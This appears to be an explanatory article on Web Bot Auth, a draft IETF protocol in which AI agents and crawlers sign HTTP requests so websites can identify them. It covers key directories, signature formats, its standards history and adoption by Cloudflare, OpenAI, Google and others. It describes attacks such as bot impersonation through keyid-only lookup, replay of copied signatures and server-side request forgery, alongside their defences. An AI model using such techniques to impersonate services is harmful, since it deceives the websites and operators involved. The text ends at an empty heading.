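# Web Bot Auth: signed requests that identify AI agents and crawlers

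## Why websites cannot tell which bot is calling, and what Cloudflare proposed

Web Bot Auth is a protocol in which automated clients sign their requests to websites and publish the keys that verify those signatures. A website can check the signature to tell which service sent the request. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, proposed the protocol in 2025. Since 1 September 2026 it has been a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards.

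The clients here are bots. Some are crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. Others are agents, which are programs, often controlled by an AI model, that visit websites to carry out a task. The bot operator is the company or person that runs a bot and holds its signing key. The end user is the person or system whose instructions an agent follows.

### The name, the address and the password

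An online shop might receive a request that names a well-known AI company's agent as its sender. The shop may want to let the real agent in, because it is probably acting for a customer, but keep out a scraper using its name. The shop has little evidence beyond the request and the network address it came from. An HTTP request, the message a browser or bot sends to fetch a page, is a few lines of text. The first line gives the action and the page. The lines below it are headers, which give further details, such as the name of the website.

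A client names its own software in one of these headers, the User-Agent. When Cloudflare proposed the protocol, it gave the example of a request whose User-Agent ends in "Chrome/113.0.0 MyBotCrawler/1.1", meaning a bot named MyBotCrawler that works through the Chrome browser. Anyone can put the same text in their own request, so the name doesn't prove who sent it.

Honest agents have a different problem with the User-Agent header. Many of them drive a real browser and need sites to treat them as that browser so that pages display properly, but their operators also want sites to distinguish their traffic from other traffic, and a single header serves both needs poorly. Cloudflare observed that agents often just send Chrome's User-Agent, although the HTTP standard discourages this.

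So websites also look at the IP address, the number that identifies the sender's connection. It is much harder to fake than a name, because the reply goes back to that address. Some operators, including Google, publish the addresses their bots use. Sites can also check Google's crawlers with a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name that belongs to an address. For Googlebot, that name should end in googlebot.com. Google offers these checks to site owners worried that "spammers or other troublemakers" are using its name.

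Identifying a bot by its published IP addresses works tolerably for a company with its own network. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the protocol, explains why it works much less well for a small operator that rents servers in someone else's cloud. The cloud company owns the addresses and lists them as its own. The bot operator then lists them again, and little connects that second list to whoever is renting the machines. Several companies may share one address, and addresses change as the infrastructure does. An operator can buy a dedicated block, but this is expensive, takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

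Companies with more resources have trouble too. Casey Gowrie of Vercel, a web hosting company, told an IETF meeting in Madrid in July 2025 that Vercel verified more than 100 bots and had to maintain a library of methods for doing so (IETF, 2025, minutes). At the same meeting, Needham and Craig (2025) estimated in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* that bots made about 23% of requests to the BBC's main website, with 10 to 100 million pages going to bots every day. They said the scale was hard to assess because identification was so inaccurate, so the 23% is a rough figure.

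A website and a bot's operator could agree on a secret that identifies the bot. This is usually a bearer token, a string of characters that the site accepts from whoever presents it. Meunier and Major think this is workable for "select partnerships" but impractical beyond them. A crawler that visits a million sites would need a million separate arrangements. If it used one secret everywhere, any of those sites could leak it or use it to impersonate the crawler, and the operator would have to contact all of them to replace it.

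### What a signature adds

Public-key cryptography lets a sender prove that it holds a secret without revealing it. The bot operator generates two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The operator's software uses the private key and the text of a message to compute a signature, a string of characters sent with the message. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature fits the message and that the matching private key produced it. The public key can't be used to make new signatures, so websites don't need to keep it secret.

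One key pair can therefore serve for every website the bot visits, and the operator needs no prior dealings with any of them. An impostor can copy the bot's name, but cannot sign a fresh request. (It can try to reuse a signature it has copied from somewhere, which is known as replay. Signatures carry an expiry time partly for this reason.)

A website can check the signature itself or leave that to a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare's that receives the site's traffic first and passes on what it allows. Whichever one checks the signature is called the verifier. Many sites use a reverse proxy, and it is important for small shops, which are unlikely to write their own signature-checking code.

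### The two proposals of May 2025

People at the IETF were discussing the problem before Cloudflare had published a design. A side meeting at the IETF's March 2025 meeting led to a mailing list on how bots might authenticate themselves to ordinary websites, and Nottingham (2025) passed on the announcement that month. On 15 April, Thibault Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, posted two Internet-Drafts to the list. Internet-Drafts are IETF working documents that anyone may submit. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) dealt with signing requests, and its companion covered how an operator publishes its keys.

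Meunier adapted HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing parts of an HTTP message that the IETF had published in February 2024 as RFC 9421, and narrowed it to one use. On the mailing list, Dennis Jackson asked why he had not chosen DPoP, an existing method by which a client proves that it holds a key when it presents an access token. Meunier (2025) replied that DPoP could also work, but he preferred HTTP Message Signatures for "a first pass", mostly because that standard already defines how to turn a request into an exact string of text for signing. This helps when nobody has yet settled which parts of the request to sign.

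Cloudflare took the idea to a wider public in its post of 15 May 2025, which offered two ways for a bot to authenticate itself. One was Meunier's: the bot signs the name of the website it is calling and adds headers that carry the signature, its period of validity and a pointer to the operator's public key. OpenAI had already begun to sign the requests of Operator, its browsing agent, with HTTP Message Signatures. (Cloudflare's post has the agent signing with a public key. This is a slip: Meunier's draft of the month before correctly has the private key.)

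The other proposal, request mTLS, works one layer further down, in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the website proves its identity, by presenting a certificate when the connection opens. In mutual TLS, or mTLS, the client presents one as well. If a public website asks for a certificate and an ordinary visitor has none, the visitor gets an obscure error and can't get past it. To avoid this, Cloudflare proposed a one-bit flag that a bot sends while setting up the connection to signal that it has a certificate. Ordinary browsers never send the flag, so the site can ask for certificates only from clients that will provide them.

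Cloudflare gave priority to HTTP Message Signatures because RFC 9421, which defines them, was a published standard with several implementations, while the flag relied on another proposal that was still waiting for IETF adoption. Changing the TLS software on servers had also proved harder than changing how they handle HTTP. Meunier's draft adds that the signature is part of the request and stays with it through any intermediaries, whereas a client's certificate authenticates only one connection, which ends at the proxy. For sites behind a proxy, this is probably the strongest reason.

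Signing every request adds overhead, which Cloudflare conceded might be notable. It said mTLS might suit site owners who worry about bandwidth. Brian Campbell also suggested mTLS as the approach with less overhead at an IETF meeting in Montréal in November 2025, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. Cloudflare's post included no measurements of the overhead but promised to report on it as adoption grew.

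Cloudflare also has its own interests here. It sells bot management to websites and planned to build the signatures into those products. Bot traffic also comes from Cloudflare's own machines, where customers run software. Meunier told the Madrid meeting that these customers' requests look as if Cloudflare had made them.

### Why an honest operator wants recognition

Signing is voluntary, so the protocol is useful only if operators gain something by it. The clearest account of what they gain is in Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for the Madrid meeting about reCAPTCHA, Google's service for keeping abusive bots off websites. Such services put much of their effort into detecting automation because it so often means abuse. Agents are automated too, so they are "guilty by association". The end user wants the task done, the operator wants its agent to succeed, and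 the site wants the customer, but the anti-abuse services, Google's included, "are in the way right now". The slides conclude that agents will need special treatment to get through, which a service can hardly give them if it cannot recognise them.

Recognition also lets an operator build a reputation, but an agent platform sends traffic for many end users, and a few bad ones can damage the operator's reputation with every site. Google therefore wanted a way to separate different users' traffic under pseudonyms, without learning who they are, and a channel for telling an operator that a particular interaction was bad. Web Bot Auth identifies only the service that signs the requests and provides neither of the features Google wanted.

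Operators of established crawlers worry about impersonation. Martin Splitt, who presented Google's crawling infrastructure in Madrid, wanted to stop other bots from damaging the reputation of Google's crawler. None of this gives a scraper that expects to be blocked a reason to sign its requests. Meunier and Major accept this limit. They wrote the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them across requests.

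### From proposal to working-group draft

The Madrid meeting was an exploratory session to decide whether the IETF should take up the work. When asked whether the IETF was the right place for it, 120 people said yes, one said no and six gave no opinion. The IETF approved a charter and formed the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. The charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, tasks the group with standardising ways for crawlers and agents to authenticate themselves to websites meant for people. It excludes authenticating the end user, assigning reputations to bots and detecting bots that choose not to take part.

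Although the participants had agreed on a venue, they had not agreed on the problem to solve. In Montréal, less than two weeks after the charter was approved, Campbell and others pushed back on the drafts and asked the group to define the problem and its use cases first. Several speakers worried that the work could threaten anonymous browsing. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations, and one chair, David Schinazi, said they had perhaps "jumped the gun". Meunier agreed that his proposal had jumped to a solution.

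Drafting continued, and Sandor Major of Google joined as co-author in the March 2026 version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026). That version was still intended for Informational status, which the IETF uses for documents that do not set a standard. In the August 2026 version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) changed the intended status to Standards Track and merged in the separate draft on publishing keys. The working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that the group had until then gone roughly ten months without any documents of its own, while the protocol was already in use.

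Before adoption, the draft was an individual submission with, in the IETF's words, "no formal standing" in the standards process. Adoption made it the group's own working document, so the group now decides what goes into it, rather than its two authors. It is still an Internet-Draft, and the group may change any part of it or abandon it. To become a standard, it must get the group's agreement, pass review by the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards, and be published as an RFC. At adoption it had not gone to the IESG, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

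The group is well behind schedule. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* (2025) history page, the group was due to send the IESG two specifications by 30 April 2026, one on authentication and one on conveying further information about a bot, and an operational guide by 31 August. It adopted the signature draft one day after the last deadline. In early September, the IETF's page for the group still listed no document for any of these three deliverables.

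As of early December 2026, the 1 September version appears to be the latest, and there is no sign of a further decision by the group. The IETF met again in San Francisco in November. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes the identification of AI agents as a recurring theme at the meeting, but the sessions she discusses belonged to other groups, which work on delegated access, the identity of software services, and tracing what agents do. Also in November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a new coalition, with no named members, was bringing agent identity to the IETF.

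## Signing requests: the bot operator's task, and who does it

Operators can sign requests before the IETF finishes the standard, and several companies already do. An operator needs a key pair, a small file on a domain it controls, and software that adds three headers to each request. Operators who want Cloudflare to recognise their bot must also register it. The main instructions are in Meunier and Major's September 2026 draft and in Cloudflare's guide for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, last updated on 27 August 2026. The two differ on some points, and one of these differences can make a correctly signed request fail.

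### Making and publishing the key

Cloudflare accepts only Ed25519 keys, which are short and widely supported. An operator following its guide creates the private key with one command in OpenSSL, a free cryptography program, and derives the public key with another. Meunier and Major also allow other public-key algorithms, such as RSA, but forbid signing with a secret shared between bot and website, because either side could then have made the signature. An operator who wants websites to tell two agents apart should give each its own key and directory.

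The key directory is a file at a fixed path on the operator's domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. A verifier that knows the domain therefore knows where to look. Meunier and Major give this example:

```
{"keys":[{
  "kty":"OKP",
  "crv":"Ed25519",
  "kid":"poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x":"JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs",
  "use":"sig"
}]}
```

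The public key is `x`, while `kty` and `crv` give its type. The `kid` is the key's thumbprint, a short hash of those three values. Another example in the draft gives the same key a different `kid`, which must be a mistake, since the same key always has the same thumbprint. Operators can add dates for when the key's validity starts (`nbf`) and ends (`exp`). Cloudflare ignores both, so an expiry date in the directory won't stop it from accepting a key.

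The operator must serve the file over HTTPS and without a redirect, because verifiers must not follow redirects. The operator should also check that its own bot protection lets verifiers fetch the file.

Anyone can copy a public key, so an impostor could put the same directory on another domain and try to register it. To prevent this, Cloudflare requires the operator's server to sign the directory response once with each key the operator wants to use. The signature covers the domain, so an impostor without the private key can't produce one for a different domain. Meunier and Major also recommend these signatures, but they let a verifier that fetched the directory itself use the keys even if the signatures are missing.

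The protocol has no registration step, but Cloudflare has one for operators who want their bots listed in its directory. Laxman announced in *BotBase for Operators* on 28 August 2026 that the form was now under "Application Security", in a section called BotBase. Cloudflare's guide, updated the day before the form moved, still points to "Manage Account". On the form, the operator chooses request signatures as the verification method and enters the address of its key directory.

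Cloudflare's staff used to review every submission by hand, and the number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. Software now validates the signatures and sends only doubtful cases to staff. Operators can see whether Cloudflare has accepted their bot and, if not, why. A bot's verified status depends on its conduct as well as its signature.

### A signed request, line by line

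For every request, the bot's software writes out a short text called the signature base and signs it. The draft includes test vectors, which are worked examples that programmers use to check their code. In one of them, a bot whose keys are at signature-agent.test is calling example.com. The signature base has three lines. The first is the domain of the website:

```
"@authority": example.com
```

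It ties the signature to that site, so example.com can't pass the request on to another shop and pose as the bot there. The second line gives the location of the operator's keys:

```
"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"
```

Without it, someone could change that location in transit to another domain that publishes a copy of the same key. The third line begins by listing what the signature covers, which is the two lines above:

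```
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2")
```

The same line continues with the signature's parameters, separated by semicolons, in this order:

- `created=1735689600` is the start of the signature's life, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. Here it is 1 January 2025.
- `keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"` is the thumbprint of the public key, the same value as `kid` in the directory above. It tells the verifier which key to use if the directory holds several.
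- `alg="ed25519"` names the signature algorithm.
- `expires=4889289600` is the end of the signature's life, 36,500 days after the start.
- `nonce="n9p433xm...YsauiA=="`, shortened here, is a random value meant for a single use.
- `tag="web-bot-auth"` marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature, so that a verifier can discard signatures made for other purposes.

These parameters are part of the signed text, so nobody can move the expiry date without invalidating the signature.

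The software signs the three lines with the private key and adds the result to the request, in these headers (the last two shortened):

```
Signature-Agent: agent2="https://signature-agent.test"
Signature-Input: sig2=(...);created=...;tag=...
Signature: sig2=:RdNFx5Bj6au3...EwYCCg==:
```

Signature-Agent gives the location of the keys, Signature-Input repeats the contents of the third line, and Signature contains the signature. The verifier rebuilds the signature base from the request it received, because the bot doesn't send it. The check fails if the domain or anything else the signature covers has changed.

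This example is unsuitable for a working bot. RFC 9421 publishes the private key for anyone to use in tests, and the century-long lifetime is there only to keep the example from going out of date. The labels also seem to break the draft's rule that the entry in Signature-Agent should have the same label as the signature. The entry is labeled `agent2` and the signature `sig2`.

Cloudflare publishes libraries for Rust and TypeScript, so programmers don't have to write all this themselves. It also runs a test page that returns status code 200 for a verified request and 400 for one it can't interpret. A 401 can mean either that the format is right but the key is unknown, or that Cloudflare knows the key but the signature failed.

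### What to sign, and for how long

The draft requires operators to sign at least the Signature-Agent entry and either the website's domain or the full address of the page. Signing only the domain is simplest and will tempt many operators, but it lets anyone who copies the signature replay it until it expires, for any page on the site and for submitting forms as well as reading. HTTPS hides the headers from strangers on the network, so the people most likely to copy a signature are those who handle the request after decryption, such as people who run a proxy or can read the site's logs.

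Meunier and Major recommend that operators who want a narrower signature add more components:

| Component | What it limits the signature to | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `@method` | One kind of action, such as fetching a page | Leaves the page open unless the bot signs that too |
| `@path` | One page | Leaves out the query string, the part of an address after the question mark |
| `@target-uri` | One full address, with its query string | Fails if a proxy reorders the query string |
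| `@query-param` | Chosen parts of the query string | Fails at Cloudflare, which recommends signing the whole query with `@query` |

None of these covers the body of a request, which is where an agent filling in an order form would usually put the order. To protect the body, the agent has to put a hash of it in a Content-Digest header and sign that header. Meunier and Major left this optional because most bots only fetch pages, and because an agent would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. Cloudflare advises signing the header only if nothing could alter the message on the way.

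The draft recommends that a signature last no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. If the lifetime is very short, a request can fail because the two computers' clocks disagree or because it arrives late. But a minute is long enough for nearly any request to arrive, and a bot that signs each request afresh seems unlikely to need a day.

OpenAI's early practice was in between. The programmer Simon Willison published the headers of a ChatGPT agent request from August 2025, whose signature covered the domain, method and path and was valid for exactly one hour. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows another signature from the same month with the same lifetime. Someone who copied one of these could have repeated the action on the same page for an hour, possibly with a different query string.

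A nonce could close even that gap if the verifier recorded every nonce it received and refused repeats. Cloudflare recommends including a nonce but doesn't check or record it, so the nonces in ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025 didn't prevent replay there. Checking nonces is difficult for a large network because all the servers that might receive a copied request would need to share one up-to-date record. Sites behind Cloudflare therefore rely on the expiry time and the choice of signed components for protection against replay.

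Reusing one signature for many requests also saves bandwidth, because HTTP compression can send a repeated header once and then refer back to it, but must send each new signature in full. Meunier and Major still advise against reuse, because anyone who sees a reusable signature can use it like a password. For the same reason, they warn operators not to have users paste long-lived signatures into other companies' tools.

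### Replacing a key, and losing one

A routine key change is easy. The operator adds the new key to its directory, keeps the old one there until it expires, and then removes it. Websites identify the operator by the directory's address, so a new key doesn't change the operator's identity.

A stolen key is harder to deal with because the draft has no way to revoke it by telling verifiers at once to stop trusting it. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for verifiers to fetch the directory again. Verifiers normally keep a copy for as long as the directory's caching header allows, which is 86,400 seconds (one day) in the examples from both Cloudflare and the draft. A verifier that fetched the directory just before the removal can therefore accept the stolen key for another day.

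A short signature lifetime limits what someone can do with a copied signature. But a thief with the private key can sign new requests to any website, with valid times, for as long as verifiers accept the key. Meunier and Major therefore seem wrong, in the case of a stolen key, to call signature lifetimes "the only lever that acts faster". Shorter caching would help more. Letting verifiers keep a directory for only an hour would cut the exposure to about an hour, but require up to 24 times as many fetches.

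The operator also has to keep the directory online. Under the draft, a verifier that can't reach the directory must not discard the keys it already has, because any outage would otherwise cut off an honest bot everywhere. Taking the directory down therefore doesn't disable a stolen key, and a thief who could knock it offline might keep the key working for longer than a day. Cloudflare's guide doesn't state how often Cloudflare re-reads the directories of registered bots, so an operator can't tell from it how soon Cloudflare will stop accepting a removed key.

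### The Signature-Agent header has two forms

The most awkward disagreement between the documents concerns the format of one header. Early versions of the protocol sent Signature-Agent as a plain string. Meunier changed it to a dictionary, a list of labelled entries, in his draft of 20 October 2025. This lets a request carry more than one signature, each with its own key location. The difference on the page is small:

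```
Signature-Agent: "https://signature-agent.test"
Signature-Agent: agent2="https://signature-agent.test"
```

The current draft, co-written by a Cloudflare engineer, requires bots to send the dictionary form and allows verifiers to accept the string as well. But Cloudflare's August guide still follows older drafts, and it warns that verification will fail if a request uses the dictionary form. Cloudflare also rejects any signature containing the `key` parameter, which the dictionary form requires in Signature-Input. A bot that follows the current draft exactly would therefore fail Cloudflare's verification.

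The January 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* already listed `key` as an unsupported parameter but did not warn about dictionaries. Cloudflare had added the warning by August, so it evidently knew about the mismatch. As of early December 2026, no newer guide appears to lift the restriction, though Cloudflare may have changed its software without updating the page.

The large signers format the `Signature-Agent` header differently. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, its agent sends the dictionary form, `g="https://agent.bot.goog"`. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, updated in late November 2026, still gives the header as the plain string `"https://chatgpt.com"`. Google tells site owners that providers supporting the protocol "likely verify this automatically", which is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's guide. Cloudflare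 may make an exception for Google, or recognise its agent by IP address instead.

For a new operator mainly concerned with sites behind Cloudflare, the string form is safer for now, though it breaks the draft's rule and other verifiers may refuse it. The operator can quickly check whether the restriction still applies by sending a dictionary-form request to Cloudflare's test page.

### Who signs

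OpenAI describes the broadest signing of any large AI company. It says the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work signs its outbound requests, with all three headers on each. This succeeds the signing OpenAI began with Operator, and several security providers still list the traffic as "ChatGPT Agent". For OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, the company's April 2026 crawler documentation instead gives site owners a User-Agent and a list of IP addresses.

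As of June 2026, Google signed only some requests from Google-Agent, its name for AI agents running on its infrastructure, and called the work experimental. It advises websites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agents as well as signatures, because some genuine Google-Agent requests are unsigned.

Amazon offers signing as a service to businesses that run agents in the browser of its Bedrock AgentCore platform. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) that the browser could create the keys, sign the requests and register the identity with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security. This spares customers nearly all the work described above, though they still have to turn signing on, which is a setting in AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput*. Even then, AWS warns in its troubleshooting notes that requests from new windows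 or contexts opened by a customer's code are unsigned, because signing relies on a browser extension that works only in the default browser context.

A signature from AgentCore is also less specific than one from a company's own crawler. In October 2025 Cloudflare wrote that the AgentCore team wanted each customer to sign with its own key, so that websites would see individual agents instead of one large service. Rijo reported in September 2026 that AgentCore was still signing with a service key and that customer keys were only planned. Until customers sign with their own keys, a website can't use the signature to tell one AgentCore customer from another.

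Cloudflare signs requests from some of its own tools. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, URL Scanner, which produces security reports on web pages, has a different signature from Browser Rendering, the general service it runs on. In an example request Cloudflare published in July 2025, URL Scanner has an ordinary Chrome browser's User-Agent. The signature lets URL Scanner identify itself without changing that User-Agent. Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents, offers signing in beta to customers who request it.

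Meta appears to have joined them, though it has made no announcement. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, had seen signatures since about 12 October 2026 on some requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and from the crawler Meta-WebIndexer. Segura infers from the traffic that Meta is testing the protocol. At the end of October, Meta's crawler documentation still described only checks by IP address.

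### How much traffic is signed

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, has the best-defined count. It surveyed the technical and safety features of 30 AI agents and found one, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests cryptographically. Six of the 30 had User-Agents like Chrome's and residential or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors. The index counts products, so a heavily used agent has the same weight as one that hardly anyone uses. It also predates Google's guidance and Meta's first signatures, so the number of agents that sign would probably be higher now.

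Cloudflare's public bot directory, on its Radar site, has a field for the address of a bot's key directory. *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* fills it in, and so does the entry for Cloudflare's own tool for fetching robots.txt files, in which websites state their rules for crawlers. The entries give no total for listed bots that publish keys, so finding it would require counting the entries that fill in this field. Laxman's figure of "hundreds of bots" in the directory includes those that Cloudflare identifies by IP address or reverse DNS.

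Neither source gives the share of requests that are signed. Segura described Meta's signed requests only as "a relatively small number" and concluded that sites still need other detection methods. His employer sells such methods, but Google gives websites much the same advice about its own agent.

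## Checking signatures: the website's task, and who does it

A website can ignore signatures and answer a signed request like any other. To use them, the site needs a verifier that can get the operator's public key and check the signature with it. Google lists the steps for checking its own agent, and Meunier and Major give the general rules in their September 2026 draft.

### From headers to a result

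The verifier works through five steps:

1. It reads the three headers. If it can't parse them, it may reject the request with status code 400. It may ignore signatures without the `web-bot-auth` tag, and it should refuse any that arrive over an unencrypted connection.
2. It looks for the key, using the directory's address in Signature-Agent and the `keyid`. A verifier that already holds this key for this address can skip the next step.
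3. It fetches the directory. Any status code other than 200 counts as a failure, including a redirect. The verifier keeps a copy, so usually only a bot's first request triggers a fetch.
4. It checks the signature and its dates. It rebuilds the signature base, tests the signature with the public key, and makes sure that the signature hasn't expired. It may also refuse signatures with very long lifetimes.
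5. It records the result.

Meunier and Major recommend keeping three results apart. AWS uses four labels for much the same purpose in AWS WAF, its firewall for websites:

| Result | When it applies | Nearest AWS label |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The signature and the key pass every check | `verified` |
| Invalid | The signature, the key, the signed parts or the dates fail a check | `invalid`, or `expired` for an expired key |
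| Unverified | The verifier can't get enough information to decide | `unknown_bot`, if the directory doesn't list the key |

Merging the third result, unverified, with either of the others causes problems. A site that treats unverified requests as invalid will turn away a legitimate bot whenever the bot's directory is down. If the site treats them as verified, anyone can get in by naming a directory that doesn't respond. Meunier and Major advise sites to consider an unverified result alongside the other signals they already have about bots.

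### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the request, though the request itself may be a replay. The signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

A scraper could register a domain that looks like a well-known AI company's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The check would correctly return "verified", because the holder of that domain's key did sign the requests. The site has to learn the real company's domain from another source, such as the company's documentation.

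The site gains a name it can rely on from one visit to the next. It can log, limit, allow or block the directory's address, much as it does with IP addresses now. This is more useful for letting bots in than for keeping them out, since a blocked operator can set up a new address and start again, which Meunier and Major don't try to prevent.

The signature also doesn't identify the end user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents acting for millions of people while servers see only the intermediaries. A request can have several signatures, such as one from Alice's agent and one from the remote browser it uses, and the verifier must check each separately. If the browser's signature covers the agent's, it shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

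A signature protects only the parts of a request that the bot signed, which usually don't include the body. Companies that sell verification sometimes claim more than this. DataDome, for example, tells customers that each signature ensures "requests remain unaltered".

### Why the verifier must look up the address and the key together

A busy verifier will hold keys from many directories. Storing them in a single list and searching it by `keyid` would let an impostor pass as any bot. A programmer might reasonably make this mistake because each `keyid` is a hash of one key.

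Suppose a shop trusts a bot whose keys are at goodbot.example, and an impostor owns impostor.example. The attack takes two requests:

1. The impostor publishes its own public key at impostor.example and sends a correctly signed request that names that address. The verifier fetches the directory, accepts the signature and stores the key.
2. The impostor sends another request, signed with the same private key and giving the same `keyid`, but with goodbot.example in Signature-Agent.

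A verifier that searches by `keyid` alone finds the impostor's key in its list. The signature verifies with that key, so the verifier attributes the request to goodbot.example. The signature also covers the Signature-Agent header, but that doesn't prevent the error, because the impostor wrote the false address there before signing.

The real bot's operator can't detect or stop this. The verifier never fetches the directory at goodbot.example, so replacing or removing the keys there has no effect.

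Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up each key together with the address that published it. The verifier then finds no entry that pairs the impostor's key with goodbot.example. It may fetch the directory at goodbot.example, but that directory doesn't list the key either, so the verifier must not attribute the request to that address. It can establish at most that the request came from the holder of the impostor's key.

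Third-party lists of bots' keys create a similar risk, since a list could pair a key with the wrong address. A verifier may rely on such a list to identify a bot only if the list includes a current signature, made with that key, over the directory that published the key. A list that gives only directory addresses is safer, because the verifier fetches the keys itself.

### Other ways the check can go wrong

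If the directory is unreachable and the verifier has no stored key for that address, the request is unverified, but this doesn't show whether the bot is honest. The verifier should retry a failed fetch after increasing delays, and shouldn't cache the failure for more than five minutes. It must keep any key it has already stored, unless the directory loads and no longer lists that key.

Meunier and Major also expect an outage to cut off an operator's requests at every verifier whose stored copy of the keys expires during the outage. This is hard to reconcile with their rule that a failed fetch must not remove a stored key. The draft probably needs to state how long a verifier may keep using an expired copy.

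A more serious danger is that the sender chooses the address that the verifier fetches. An attacker could put the address of a machine inside the verifier's own network in Signature-Agent, and the verifier would then send a request to a machine that the attacker can't reach from outside. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The main safeguard is to refuse to fetch from private and local network addresses. The verifier has to check the IP address that a domain name resolves to, because an attacker can point an ordinary-looking name at an internal machine.

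An attacker could also name a directory that is enormous, lists thousands of keys or responds very slowly. Verifiers should limit the directory's size, the number of keys and the waiting time. They should also combine simultaneous fetches of the same directory, or a burst of requests could trigger many fetches at once. A site that only needs to recognise a few known bots can avoid most of these problems by fetching their directories in advance and ignoring every other address.

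The last problem affects legitimate bots at sites behind a proxy. If a bot signs a request to shop.example and the proxy forwards it to the shop's server under an internal name, the server rebuilds the signature base with the wrong domain and the check fails. The check also fails if the proxy changes the path or a signed header. The proxy should leave the signed parts and the signature headers alone, or check the signature itself and pass the result to the server. If the proxy does the check, the server must accept the result only from the proxy, or anyone could add a header to their request saying that it had passed. A site that suddenly gets many invalid signatures from a bot it knows should probably check its proxy before blocking the bot.

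### Where and when to check

A website that checks signatures itself has full control and does not depend on another company's verdict. If a reverse proxy checks them instead, it takes over the computing work and can share one copy of each directory among all the sites it serves. Leaving the checks to the proxy seems better for most sites that already have one, since they would otherwise have to build and maintain all the safeguards above. A site behind Cloudflare that wants to check signatures itself can ask Cloudflare support to turn off Cloudflare's check. Cloudflare will then use other methods, such as reverse DNS, to identify verified bots.

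Two layers of bot detection can interfere with each other. Vercel's *Bot Management* (as of November 2026) warns that Vercel's bot protection doesn't work behind another reverse proxy, partly because the proxy hides signals the protection relies on. A proxy should interfere less with signature checks than with IP checks, because signatures don't depend on the connection.

The site can also choose when to check. For urgent requests, Google suggests sending the response first and validating the signature afterwards, before it expires. If the check fails, the site can penalise the caller's later requests. This is reasonable for a public page, where a wrong decision does little harm, but poorly suited to an order or a password change, which the site may not be able to undo.

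When a signature is false, the bot it names is the victim. If the site blocked the named address, an impostor could get an honest bot banned by sending bad signatures in its name. To penalise the impostor, the site would have to act on something else, such as the sender's IP address.

A site that gets many requests can save work by checking one signature and then giving the bot a temporary session credential for its next requests. But anyone who steals the credential can use it, possibly for longer than the original signature would have been valid.

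### Which services check

Several large security and hosting companies verify signatures for their customers:

- Cloudflare checks the signatures of bots that have registered with it, and sets a "verified bot" field that a site's own rules can use.
- AWS (2025) added support to AWS WAF in November 2025 and began allowing verified AI agents by default.
- Akamai's servers fetch the directory and validate the signature before the request reaches the customer's site, according to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*, a post from November 2025. The customer then decides what to do with the request.
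- Vercel uses signatures as one of three ways to verify bots, alongside IP addresses and reverse DNS.
- DataDome validates signatures, including those from Amazon's AgentCore.

The services differ in how much weight they give a signature. AWS WAF's rule against AI bots blocks even those AWS has verified in other ways, but it exempts bots with a valid signature. For agents on AgentCore, AWS WAF also adds a hash that represents the customer's AWS account, so sites that use AWS WAF can tell AgentCore customers apart even though their agents share a signing key.

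Vercel lets customers write firewall rules that match the Signature-Agent header. Matching the header alone is fairly safe for blocking a bot. But anyone can put any address in the header, so a rule that allows requests should also require a verified signature.

### Requests without a signature

Most requests have no signature. According to Meunier and Major, a verifier can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, because the sender may be a person or a bot, and a bot that doesn't sign isn't necessarily trying to hide. Even operators that sign, such as Google and Meta, leave some of their requests unsigned.

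Meunier and Major are right about requests that don't identify a particular sender, but their view seems too strong when the User-Agent names a bot that always signs. For example, an unsigned request that names ChatGPT Work's cloud browser as its sender would be suspicious, though a proxy might have removed the signature headers.

A site can also ask for a signature by refusing the request with status code 403 and adding an Accept-Signature header that specifies what to sign. An agent that supports this can try again with a signature, but a person's browser can't, so a site shouldn't do this to all its visitors.

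### Recognising agents by their traces

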